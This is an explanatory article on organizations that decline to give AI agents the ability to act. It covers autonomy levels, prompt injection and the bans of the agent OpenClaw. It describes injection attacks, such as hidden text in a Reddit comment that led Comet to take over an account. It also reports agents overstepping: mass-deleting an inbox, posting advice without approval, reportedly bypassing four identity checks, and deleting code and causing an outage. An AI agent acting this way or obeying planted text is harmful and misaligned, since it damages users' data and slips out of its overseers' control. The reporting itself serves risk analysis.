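# When organizations deliberately decline to give AI systems the ability to act

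## What it means to withhold the ability to act from an AI system

Organizations use artificial intelligence in two broad ways. In one, a person asks the system for an answer, a summary or a draft and decides what to do with the result. In the other, the organization connects the system to its email, databases, payment software or servers, and the system makes changes there itself. Many organizations now rely on the second. Others could but have decided against it, for all or part of their work.

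An abstention is a deliberate decision not to give an AI system an ability to act that the organization could have given it. Companies, open-source software projects, hospitals, armed forces, government offices and AI developers have all made such decisions. These decisions matter beyond the organizations themselves because some proposals for governing advanced AI depend on somebody voluntarily holding back while competitors remain free to go ahead. Past abstentions are some evidence of whether that happens, but only cases that meet the definition count, and most organizations without AI systems that can act have not abstained.

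### Agents and the ability to act

An agent is an AI system that carries out steps itself, such as sending messages, running code or changing records, as well as producing text. Definitions vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) counts any software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions within some environment, including fetching information from a website. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey report from the consultancy McKinsey, defines agents more narrowly, as systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

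An AI system is an agent if it has the ability to act, meaning the tools and permissions that let it change something outside the conversation. A tool is software the model can use, such as a web browser or a form for issuing refunds. A permission is an action that the organization's other systems allow the model's account to take.

Feng and colleagues distinguish two properties that are often confused, agency and autonomy. In their usage, agency depends on a system's tools, so a system that can call only a calculator has little of it. Autonomy is the extent to which developers let the system run without its user. If the calculator system works through many sums unattended, it has low agency and high autonomy. A system that has a browser and a code interpreter but must ask before every step has high agency and low autonomy. Neither property follows from how capable the model is, and Feng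 and colleagues argue that developers can and should choose the degree of autonomy separately. An organization that buys the strongest model still has to decide which tools to connect it to.

Mistakes change in kind once a system can act. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, contrast a chatbot's error, which a reader can notice and discard, with an agent's error, which leaves a deleted record or a completed payment behind it. Later steps then build on the wrong one, and often no log shows what the agent had assumed. Among the failures they cite from a catalogue by Microsoft's AI Red Team is a human-resources agent that terminates an employee when its user wanted only advice on poor performance. (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use "informed abstention" for an agent's own pause before a doubtful step. That is a behavior of the software. An organization abstains earlier,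 when it settles what the software may touch.)

### Four levels of autonomy

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop can give an AI system any of four roles in handling the request.

| Level | What the AI does | What it can read | What it can change | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explains | States the refund policy | The policy | Nothing | Everything else |
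| 2. Drafts | Checks the order and prepares a refund | The policy, the order and the payment history | A draft with no effect of its own | Checks the draft and issues the refund in the payment system |
| 3. Acts on approval | Issues the refund after a click | The same | The payment system, one approved refund at a time | Approves or rejects |
| 4. Acts alone | Decides on the refund and issues it | The same | The payment system, within any limits the shop sets | Watches, and can stop the system |

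Explaining and drafting are both advisory uses, in which the AI informs or recommends and a person does everything that follows. The drafting system reads much more than the explaining one, but if it gets the amount wrong, no money moves until a member of staff enters the refund. Acting on approval brings the largest change in permissions, because the shop gives the AI a credential that can move money. A person must still approve each action before it happens, an arrangement called a human in the loop.

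The shop needs no new tool to let the AI act alone. It switches off the approval step and keeps somebody watching. This arrangement is called a human on the loop, meaning the system acts by itself and a person can step in to stop it. If that person steps in after a refund has gone out, the shop probably has to ask the customer for the money back.

Real deployments blur these steps. For example, a shop might let the AI refund anything under $50 but refer larger refunds to a manager. On the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, the manager would be an "approver", whom the agent contacts only in particular circumstances. The next level up is the "observer", who only monitors. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea remote operation, and medicine has its own versions. *Guideline for Trustworthy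 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also has four levels, from an application that only assists to one with the human out of the loop. Different scales can use the same term for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes one scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at the second level and another on which the user is a "consultant" at the third.

A shop that could connect an AI system to its payment system but only lets it write drafts has withheld the ability to act entirely. If the shop makes the connection but requires a person to click to approve each action, it has withheld only the ability to act without approval.

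### Prompt injection

The message about the kettle comes from a stranger, and the AI has to read it. Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI reads, which the AI then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The programmer Simon Willison helped coin the term in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models are vulnerable because the operator's instructions and the document reach the model as one sequence, and the model cannot reliably tell from their origin which to obey.

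A planted instruction can do only as much harm as the system's permissions allow. Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a channel to the outside. Each is ordinary by itself, and many useful products combine all three. The shop's drafting system already meets the first two conditions. It may also meet the third without the shop noticing, because Willison counts loading an image or showing a clickable link as a channel. Limiting an AI to an advisory role is therefore a more reliable way to prevent a false refund than to prevent a data leak.

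Removing any one of the conditions stops this kind of theft, and the outside channel is generally the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests, but planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison approved of the design because it is enforced by fixed rules rather than a second AI that an attacker could fool.

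The evidence is poor for the seemingly obvious alternative of asking a person to approve each step. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a test with 1,053 paid developers. In each session the testers replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", which lets its coding agent, Claude Code, proceed without constant approvals and blocks commands it judges harmful, would have stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the firm Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts, drawn from 72 scenarios, against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

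Anthropic had an interest in both results, since it was making auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans that same month. Paid testers may click more freely than an engineer guarding a live database, and a clerk who approves one refund at a time is in a different position from a programmer who sees a request every few steps. Willison, who reported the figures, agreed that auto mode is better than constant clicking but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. Zero successes in 720 tries is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent, assuming the tries were independent and real attackers use similar methods. Willison responded by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For coding agents, the case for withholding permissions is therefore narrower than it was in 2025, and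 the case for relying on a tired human approver is even weaker.

### What counts as abstention

An organization that uses AI without agents may not have decided to withhold them. It may want agents but be unable to make them work with its systems. Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, reviewed 138 recorded conference talks by practitioners and found teams struggling to integrate agents with their tools and infrastructure. Several agent projects failed because they had little to do with what the business needed. Speakers also described staged rollouts, which start with simple tasks and give the agent more autonomy as trust grows. A company partway through such a rollout may look restrained from outside even though it plans to expand the agent's autonomy.

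A legal prohibition leaves the organization nothing to decide. If a statute required shops to have a person approve every refund, a shop that did not let its AI system issue refunds without approval would simply be complying. But an organization does make a choice when it holds back because it cannot tell whether it would be liable, or when it sets itself a stricter limit than the law does.

Some organizations try a system and then withdraw it. The delivery company DPD turned off its AI customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers found that it would use foul language on command, according to an *Economist* article that Willison quotes. That bot only produced offensive text, but companies can also take back an agent's ability to act after something goes wrong. A withdrawal is good evidence of how a product failed, but it reveals little about whether anyone would forgo a product that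 worked. If an organization could repair the system but announces that it will not bring it back, that later decision may count as abstention. A ban on unapproved use, meaning staff use of AI tools that their employer has forbidden or never reviewed, is not a withdrawal because the employer never granted the ability.

A case of abstention must meet three conditions. First, the organization could lawfully have bought, built or switched on the system with the means it had. Second, the decision is on record, for instance in a policy, a contract or a public statement. Third, the reasons are also on record, because otherwise an outsider cannot tell a considered refusal from a lack of money. This test favors organizations that publish their rules and misses those that refuse quietly. The published reasons may also differ from the ones that moved the people in charge.

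### How much non-use is abstention

Agents are now common in large companies. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organizations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40 percent said their organization was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations the figure was 22 percent, about the same as the year before. Twenty-seven percent of respondents from the larger organizations and 41 percent from the smaller ones reported no use of agents.

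Survey totals for AI agent deployment depend heavily on the wording. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports deployment above 50 percent, based on the *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) of 204 US executives and business leaders. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's survey, 51 percent of respondents reported agents in live production, but only 24 percent had deployed anything that met the vendor's stricter definition of an agent.

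Not every organization outside these percentages is deliberately abstaining. Across the whole economy, most firms without agents use no AI at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of US firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months, about 63 percent considered the technology not applicable to their operations, according to the state's Department of Commerce. Roughly 22 percent cited privacy or security, which could be grounds for a refusal, unlike lack of knowledge, which about as many cited. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) gives lack of skills as the most common barrier, at 70.3 percent.

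Interviews can show more than a survey about companies that use AI but stop short of agents. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports on interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies about AI in software engineering. Seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees, two were medium-sized and three were small. The researchers placed each company on a six-step maturity scale by the most advanced practice it had built into production, and recorded experiments separately. The scale measures how far a company has integrated AI into its work, so its steps do not correspond to the permissions in the refund example.

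Seven companies had reached the step at which the organization provides AI assistants for jobs such as generating and explaining code. Four had task agents, each responsible for a bounded job such as reviewing code or analyzing logs. One ran workflows in which several agents delegate work to one another. None had reached the top two steps, where agents would build whole systems from a general description or repair them unaided. All four companies with task agents had a person at least verify the output, and one, working under safety regulation, required two evaluators for code review.

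Four barriers recurred:

- The information an agent needed lay scattered across code, requirements and regulations, or was more than the model could take in at once.
- Models performed badly on in-house languages, hardware and definitions that had hardly figured in their training.
- Output varied from run to run, and tests could not establish that code did what its developers intended.
- Confidentiality rules kept data on the premises, which often meant using a smaller and weaker model.

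Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues reduce these to two problems. The agents lacked information that the developers had, and the companies had no scalable automatic way to determine whether an output was acceptable. People had to review the outputs instead, and this review became a bottleneck as the volume of generated work grew.

Little of this is deliberate withholding. Participants at eight of the twelve companies reported no experiments beyond what was already in production, so they described no more advanced system that the company was holding back. The other four companies had tried something more advanced. One, in a safety-regulated field, had an experimental set of agents that assessed the severity of malfunctions and produced a table of requirements. Using it for safety work required documented limits on its behavior, which the company could not provide because the output varied.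 Another used agents to review code, which reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours, but it had not put broader automation into production. A third had evaluated code-review agents but not adopted them.

The remaining company comes closest to deliberately withholding the ability to act. It used agents to retrieve product knowledge but avoided AI-generated code for embedded devices because reviewing and debugging that code remained difficult. The company would presumably drop this restriction once checking the code became easy. Because the participants were anonymous, outsiders cannot look up the decision. The study also cannot establish how common abstention is across industry, since it covered only twelve companies, recruited through professional networks that favored people already aware of AI. It does show how a company can have capable agents in its laboratory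 and none in the corresponding production work without having refused anything on principle.

Deliberate limits are easier to find inside companies that have adopted agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025, focusing on 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the deployed agents for which there was an answer, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent for fewer than five. Two teams limited their agents to drafting, in the sense of the refund example. One agent ran in read-only mode, where it wrote bug reports for engineers and could not modify the running service, and the other recommended actions that engineers then carried out.

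These teams had working systems and chose to restrict them, mainly because they did not trust the agents to be right every time. Pan and colleagues describe this as trading capability for controllability, and suggest that human involvement may last as a design principle even after the technology improves. Their respondents came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and the data end in November 2025, before the growth in large companies' use of agents that McKinsey measured in 2026. The teams are also anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether the read-only agent is still read-only.

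## Companies and government offices that banned the agent OpenClaw

In early 2026, several named organizations banned OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that lets a language model operate its user's computer and online accounts. Some did so within days of hearing about it.

### What OpenClaw can reach, and how it spread

Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger wrote OpenClaw to organize his own digital life and in November 2025 put it on GitHub, a site where developers share code, according to RTHK's *IT chief urges caution over OpenClaw security risks* (2026). It became popular in January under the name Clawdbot. After a trademark complaint from Anthropic, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later, so it appears under an older name in the earliest ban.

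OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine but relies on an outside language model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. The user sends it requests through a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Telegram, for example to clear an inbox. OpenClaw passes the request to the model with a description of the tools available. The model replies with a step to take, and OpenClaw carries it out and sends back the result so the model can choose the next step. According to the South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026), OpenClaw can read information stored on the computer and work the mouse and keyboard. Users can also add "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular jobs, often written by strangers. Cisco's security researchers tested one such skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge.

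In the refund example, the shop decides whether to give the AI a payment credential. But when an employee installs OpenClaw on a work laptop, the employee decides for the employer what the AI can access, because the agent can use any files and logged-in accounts the employee can open. OpenClaw also meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, so a successful prompt injection could do serious harm.

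By March 2, 2026, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub, where a star works like a bookmark, and other developers had copied its code 47,700 times. Steinberger reported 2 million visitors within a week of release, according to the Korean business site Bizhankook. These figures are a better measure of curiosity about OpenClaw than of its use. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and a new foundation took over the project.

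### Bans at technology companies

Late on January 26, Jason Grad, co-founder and chief executive of the internet proxy company Massive, told his 20 employees on Slack to keep Clawdbot off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. He called it "unvetted and high-risk". None of them had installed it yet. Because the ban covered accounts as well as machines, an employee who ran the agent at home and connected it to company email would also have broken the ban. Grad described his policy as "mitigate first, investigate second", which leaves room to allow the tool later. WIRED reported the message in February, and Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* reproduces much of the article.

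The widely repeated claim that Meta banned OpenClaw also comes from WIRED's article, which cites one anonymous Meta executive. He described an order for his own team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. He considered the software unpredictable and thought it could cause a privacy breach in an otherwise secure environment. The entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy also described an order to one team, but OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports a ban by Meta.

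Valere, a software company whose clients include Johns Hopkins University, at first banned OpenClaw entirely. On January 29 an employee posted about the agent in an internal channel for new technology to try, and the company's president quickly replied that its use was strictly forbidden. Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, told WIRED that an agent on a developer's machine could get into the company's cloud services and from there to clients' credit card information and code. He also worried that the agent was good at cleaning up traces of what it had done.

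A week later Pistone let Valere's research team run OpenClaw on an employee's old computer to look for flaws and possible fixes. He then gave a team 60 days to find out whether Valere could make OpenClaw safe enough for business, and said the company would give up on the tool if it couldn't do that in a reasonable time. This deadline and condition make Valere's refusal more deliberate than most.

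News of three bans in South Korea came out on February 8. A representative of Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, told Financial News that the company had restricted OpenClaw on its internal network and on work devices "to protect the company's information assets". The evidence is weaker for the search company Naver and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun, because Financial News cited the industry as its source for their restrictions and quoted neither company. Bizhankook reported that Danggeun had also blocked Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and that the companies had judged their security systems unable to control an agent with access to internal corporate systems.

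Financial News called these the first formal company bans on a specific AI tool in Korea since early 2025, when organizations in many countries restricted the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. DeepSeek's chatbot mostly answered questions and had little ability to act, yet Korean companies reacted to it in much the same way. Their OpenClaw bans may therefore reflect ordinary data protection more than any view about how much an AI system should do by itself.

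### Restrictions in government offices

On March 11, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices (Bloomberg Law, *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies*, 2026; at greater length in ThePrint, *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns*, 2026). Its sources, people familiar with the matter, asked for anonymity because the notices were private. The industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies did not immediately reply to questions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026).

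Some of the notices barred employees, including staff at state-run banks, from installing OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval. Some recipients had to tell their superiors about any copies already installed, so that these could be checked for security and possibly removed.

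Other Chinese warnings were public. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines, and the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance, according to *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* in Tom's Hardware. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a long interview with an IT expert who urged caution about agents in sectors from finance to energy.

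Meanwhile, Bloomberg found that local government agencies in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering startups subsidies worth millions of yuan to build on OpenClaw. Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax released their own versions, and MiniMax's shares had risen nearly 640 percent in the two months since its listing. Tencent's shares rose almost 7 percent on the day it announced three OpenClaw products, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster*, which also describes a national target of 70 percent AI penetration in key industries by 2027. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reported that people on resale sites were selling a service to uninstall the agent.

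The subsidies don't contradict the notices, because the notices protected state offices and the subsidies went to startups. But together they make the Chinese case weak evidence of reluctance to let AI act on its own. Shiv Nadar University describes the domestic versions as replacing foreign models with state-approved Chinese ones and keeping the data within the Party's jurisdiction. If the authorities were mainly worried about foreign access to data, a Chinese agent with equally broad permissions might satisfy them. A state bank that received an outright ban also had no real choice, so any decision to abstain was the authorities'.

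Hong Kong's restriction is better documented. On March 16 Sun Dong, the secretary for innovation, technology and industry, said that the Digital Policy Office had reminded all departments not to install OpenClaw on computers connected to government networks. He named excessive permissions, data leakage and system intrusion as the risks. In a written answer to a legislator on April 22, published as the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ19*, Sun widened the advice to "related AI agents". He used the word "advised", while The Standard's *Financial chief calls for improvements to OpenClaw amid cybersecurity concerns* describes a prohibition. In both accounts, the rule concerns computers on the internal network and does not rule out a test on an isolated machine.

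Hong Kong, too, was promoting agents while restricting OpenClaw. On the day Sun announced the restriction, a government-backed research center presented ClawNet, a planned open-source network that would give each agent an assigned identity and fixed limits on its actions, according to The Star's *HKGAI to launch world's first governed AI agent network amid OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). Academics from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology lead the center. In guidance on the HKUST website, the university's IT office strongly discourages installing OpenClaw on university-managed computers and prohibits it for university work.

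The United States Senate has a rule against agents in general. In March 2026, the Senate's Sergeant at Arms approved three chat tools for staff to use in official work: ChatGPT Enterprise, Google Gemini Chat and Microsoft Copilot Chat. The policy prohibits any AI platform that can independently access internal drives, email, Teams chats or other Senate resources, which rules out coding agents such as Claude Code. This account comes from *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster NPR. Chen calls Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, a senator, so the details deserve some caution. As Chen describes it, the rule would cover even an agent that could read email but not send it, so it would also guard against leaks that can happen when an AI system only gives advice.

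### The reasons and the incidents

The first company ban was a precaution. Grad wrote his message a day before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack on CVE-2026-25253, a critical flaw in OpenClaw that could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. According to the timeline in ThreatCluster's *Korean Tech Firms Ban OpenClaw Due to Security Breach Risks*, the flaw was formally published on February 1, a week before news of the Korean bans. The flaw may well have prompted the Korean companies to act, but Kakao mentioned only information assets in its statement.

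An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database, *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks*, contradicts itself on whether harm had already occurred. Its summary mentions incidents of data exposure, but its explanation classifies the case as a hazard because the underlying article reported no actual harm.

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, had an experience that supports the Meta executive's worry about unpredictability. She described how her OpenClaw installation suddenly began deleting her inbox in bulk. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. Although she was a human on the loop, she had to run to her Mac mini to end it, as Krebs on Security (2026) recounted. Bloomberg mentioned another user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026)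 describes deleted data and unauthorized purchases at businesses, with some incidents in Taiwan.

Privacy fears also had a concrete basis. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' computer security for a living, warned that some users had exposed OpenClaw's control panel to the internet, letting outsiders read information from it. Krebs on Security cited research showing that many users had done this.

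These reports establish that the failures happen, but not how often, because nobody has published a count of working installations to compare with the deleted inboxes. Companies deciding in January whether to ban OpenClaw had even less evidence. For most of them, a ban caused almost no disruption because staff had hardly begun to use the tool.

Two of the more serious incidents involved other agents. In March 2026 a Meta engineer used an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw to analyze a colleague's technical question. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026), the agent posted advice on an internal forum without the engineer's approval, and another employee followed it, giving staff access to company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta confirmed the incident to Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, and said that "no user data was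 mishandled". Tech Brew reported that the agent itself bypassed four identity checks to reach the data, which is hard to reconcile with Axios' account that an employee acted on the agent's advice. Tech Brew also reported that a misconfigured agent at Amazon's cloud business had deleted code and tried to recreate it, causing a 13-hour outage.

Banning OpenClaw would not have prevented either incident. The concern that OpenClaw is unpredictable also applies to an in-house agent with similar permissions, but the concern that no one has vetted OpenClaw's code does not.

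### The case for controlled use

Some people in the Korean industry thought the bans were a mistake and wanted companies to build and test as much as they could, according to Asia Business Daily. A company that forbids an agent learns little about how it fails. Valere's research team, by contrast, after testing OpenClaw on an old computer, recommended limiting who can give it orders and putting a password on its control panel before connecting it to the internet. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner similarly advised users to grant agents as little authority as possible and keep identity documents, bank details and passwords away from them.

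Much of the argument for controls comes from companies that sell them. The security company grith complains that businesses are making "binary choices (ban or allow)" and offers its own product as a third option. The product checks each file read, command and network request against more than ten filters before the agent can proceed. It blocks dangerous operations and holds doubtful ones for a person to review.

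Hancom's *What are AI Agent Security Risks?* describes three ways of containing an agent. Nvidia's NemoClaw isolates the space where the agent runs, Genspark puts it in a dedicated cloud, and Perplexity gives it a separate local device. Hancom then recommends its own Agentic OS. Ben Seri, one of the experts who warned against OpenClaw in February, was quoted in Fortune (2026) as saying "The only rule is that it has no rules". He also has a commercial interest, as co-founder of a company that sells protection against security threats.

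They have a commercial interest, but a separate device or an isolated workspace does limit what a hijacked agent can reach. It also limits OpenClaw's usefulness, because people want the agent for what it can reach. On an old computer with no real accounts, it cannot clear anybody's inbox. Once it has access to the inbox, a filter that lets it delete one message has to detect that deleting all of them is a mistake. Valere's researchers concluded that users must "accept that the bot can be tricked", for instance by a malicious email.

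OpenClaw's developers have since added many of the missing controls. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, brought stronger sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off space), role-based permissions, approval steps and auditing. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, judged that the project was increasingly able to meet businesses' security concerns, "but not necessarily by default". The sandbox, for instance, did not switch on automatically. An administrator could set up a fairly well-contained agent, but an employee who installed it without help probably would not. Even a company that runs OpenClaw itself therefore has a reason to ban private installations.

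### What became of the bans

In late September, OpenClaw's developers announced a version for organizations with sensitive data. In the announcement, *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) wrote that the default position of IT departments in most organizations was to ban such platforms altogether. Lin was promoting a product as the solution but had little reason to exaggerate how unwelcome OpenClaw was. The Slovenian magazine Monitor also reported, in *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026), that company IT departments had begun banning the tool in large numbers. Neither source gave a figure. McKinsey measured growth in large companies' use of agents that summer, so a good many may well be refusing OpenClaw while expanding their use of other agents.

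Public reporting on most of the individual bans stops within weeks of their announcement.

| Organization | What it forbade | Who said so | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive | Use on company hardware or with work-linked accounts | The chief executive | Unclear |
| One team at Meta | Use on regular work laptops | An anonymous executive | Unclear; Meta has built its own agents |
| Valere | All use, then all except a research test | The chief executive | Result of the 60-day investigation unclear |
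| Kakao | Use on the internal network and work devices | A company representative | Unclear for staff; customers can connect OpenClaw to Kakao services |
| Naver and Danggeun | Use inside the company | Press reports | Unclear |
| Chinese state bodies | Installation on office devices, in some cases only without approval | Anonymous sources | Unclear |
| Hong Kong government | Installation on computers connected to its network | The responsible minister | Repeated in April for agents generally; no reported repeal |
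| US Senate | AI platforms that can independently access Senate resources | NPR, as relayed by Chen | In force on September 23 |

The two clearest remaining cases are public bodies, the Hong Kong government and the Senate. In July, Sun told Hong Kong's legislature that government guidelines give AI tools only an assistive role and require departments to review AI-assisted content before publishing it. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ8*, which contains the answer, does not mention OpenClaw, but it describes advisory use of AI across the government and refers to a catalog of more than 260 approved AI solutions for tasks such as summarizing, translating and drafting. Hong Kong's civil servants can therefore use many AI tools for advisory work, and Senate staff have three chat tools for the same purpose.

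After banning its staff from using OpenClaw, Kakao connected the agent to PlayMCP, its platform for linking AI services to outside tools, DigitalToday reported. Users can now let their own OpenClaw agents work with Kakao's calendar, maps, gift shop and music service, and with a KakaoTalk chat in which users write to themselves. The connection requires consent and a one-time token that expires after ten minutes, and users can disconnect in the settings. The ban evidently did not reflect a general objection to agents that act for people. Kakao imposed it to protect its own data, while customers who connect OpenClaw put theirs at risk, so the two decisions do not necessarily conflict.

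Meta tried to buy OpenClaw in early 2026 and later began building a similar agent, Hatch, according to Gizmodo. Its engineers already had the in-house tool that caused the March incident. By October Meta had another agent, Muse, which Amazon was blocking because Muse did not identify itself as a bot. Whether or not the anonymous executive's rule about laptops lasted, Meta as a company wanted agents that it controlled. Microsoft took a similar course without a reported ban. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, and by May the company was testing a desktop product based on OpenClaw.

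OpenAI, which began the work on the enterprise version before donating it to the OpenClaw Foundation, grants much more access. It lets OpenClaw agents work with all of its codebases. Lin quotes an OpenAI engineer who praises the agent Androidclaw for tracing a fault, writing the fix and merging it into the company's code. The software company Red Hat is also running a pilot. An enterprise version removes much of the reason for a ban at organizations that objected to the original's lack of security controls.

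Staff can also undermine a ban that remains in force. The Chinese notices included a request that employees report existing installations, which suggests that the authorities expected to find some. According to the AI-written summary in ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), the security site The Hacker News in October described employees connecting personal agents to company systems, often without the IT department's approval. An employee may click through a consent screen for a cloud account, let the agent's browser use saved passwords, or give the agent an access key.

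The summary doesn't estimate how common this is, but it shows why the wording of a ban matters. Kakao's reported restriction covered its network and work devices. If an employee authorized an agent on a home computer to use a work account in an outside cloud service, the agent might use neither the network nor a work device. Massive's ban on work-linked accounts does cover that case, though the company would still have to notice that an agent, rather than the employee, was using the account.

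## Employers advised to block AI browsers

Eight weeks before Massive banned OpenClaw, the research firm Gartner advised employers to block a whole class of agents, web browsers with a built-in AI system. Its note of December 1, 2025, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, covered browsers such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, both released that year. The trade press repeated the advice widely, but there is little evidence that employers followed it.

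### What an AI browser adds to an ordinary one

An ordinary browser fetches and displays a page, and the user does the rest. Gartner defines an AI browser as one with two further features, according to TechRadar's *Gartner advisory states AI browsers are NOT your friend*.

One feature of AI browsers is a sidebar, a chat panel next to the page. When the user asks for a summary or a translation, the browser sends the page's content to a language model, usually on the vendor's servers, and shows the reply. The browser may also send content from other tabs. Chrome's built-in assistant can read up to ten open tabs, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026).

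The other is an agent that clicks and types. To book a flight, for example, the model examines the page and picks a field or button, the browser fills it in or presses it, and the model examines the result. This happens in the user's own browser, on sites where the user may already be logged in. If a clerk at the shop in the refund example has the payment system open, the agent can issue refunds even though the shop never gave any AI system a payment credential.

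A sidebar without the agent is an advisory use.

### Gartner's reasons and conditions

In the note, Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts objected that the default settings of AI browsers "prioritize user experience over security". Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists some dangers that arise from the sidebar alone, chiefly the loss of confidential data to the vendor's cloud. Others arise only with the agent, which might book the wrong flight, enter a password on a fraudulent site, or obey a prompt injection.

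Brave, which makes a competing browser, had already demonstrated such an injection. *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy* (Hurley, 2025) describes how text hidden in a Reddit comment made Comet extract the user's email address and begin taking over the account. Perplexity said it had worked with Brave to fix the problem. In November, the security company Cato Networks showed that attackers could also manipulate an AI browser without planting text on a page, by adding instructions to the web address of a legitimate site.

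Gartner also thought employees would be tempted to have AI browsers do tasks that are "mandatory, repetitive, and less interesting", such as cybersecurity training. If the agent clicks through the course, the employer's records show that the employee completed it, but the employee has learned nothing. Security patches cannot fix this, since no attacker is involved and the agent is doing what its user asked. A more capable agent would probably make the problem worse by passing the test more often. Xu recommended in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers* that employers forbid the practice in their acceptable-use policies.

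The advice was to block "for now", and Gartner did describe how an employer might allow the browsers. The employer would first assess the AI service behind the browser and block the product if its security was inadequate. If the service passed, staff would have to learn that anything on their screens might go to the vendor. Xu added conditions for a trial:

- Only employees who understand AI well take part.
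- They use the browser for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data or critical applications.
- They watch the agent as it works and stop it if it behaves erratically.
- The employer turns off any setting that lets the vendor keep data to improve its models.

Several practitioners doubted that employers could meet the first requirement. In TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*, Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI said that vendors will not let customers audit how a proprietary model works. Akhil Verghese, who runs an AI consultancy, said that the terms of service may change after the assessment.

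If they are right, it is hard to see what would end the block. Gartner itself estimated that understanding the risks would take "years, not months", according to Thurrott's *Gartner*. It thought organizations with little tolerance for risk might have to block the browsers for even longer, because agents would keep making mistakes.

### How many employers followed the advice

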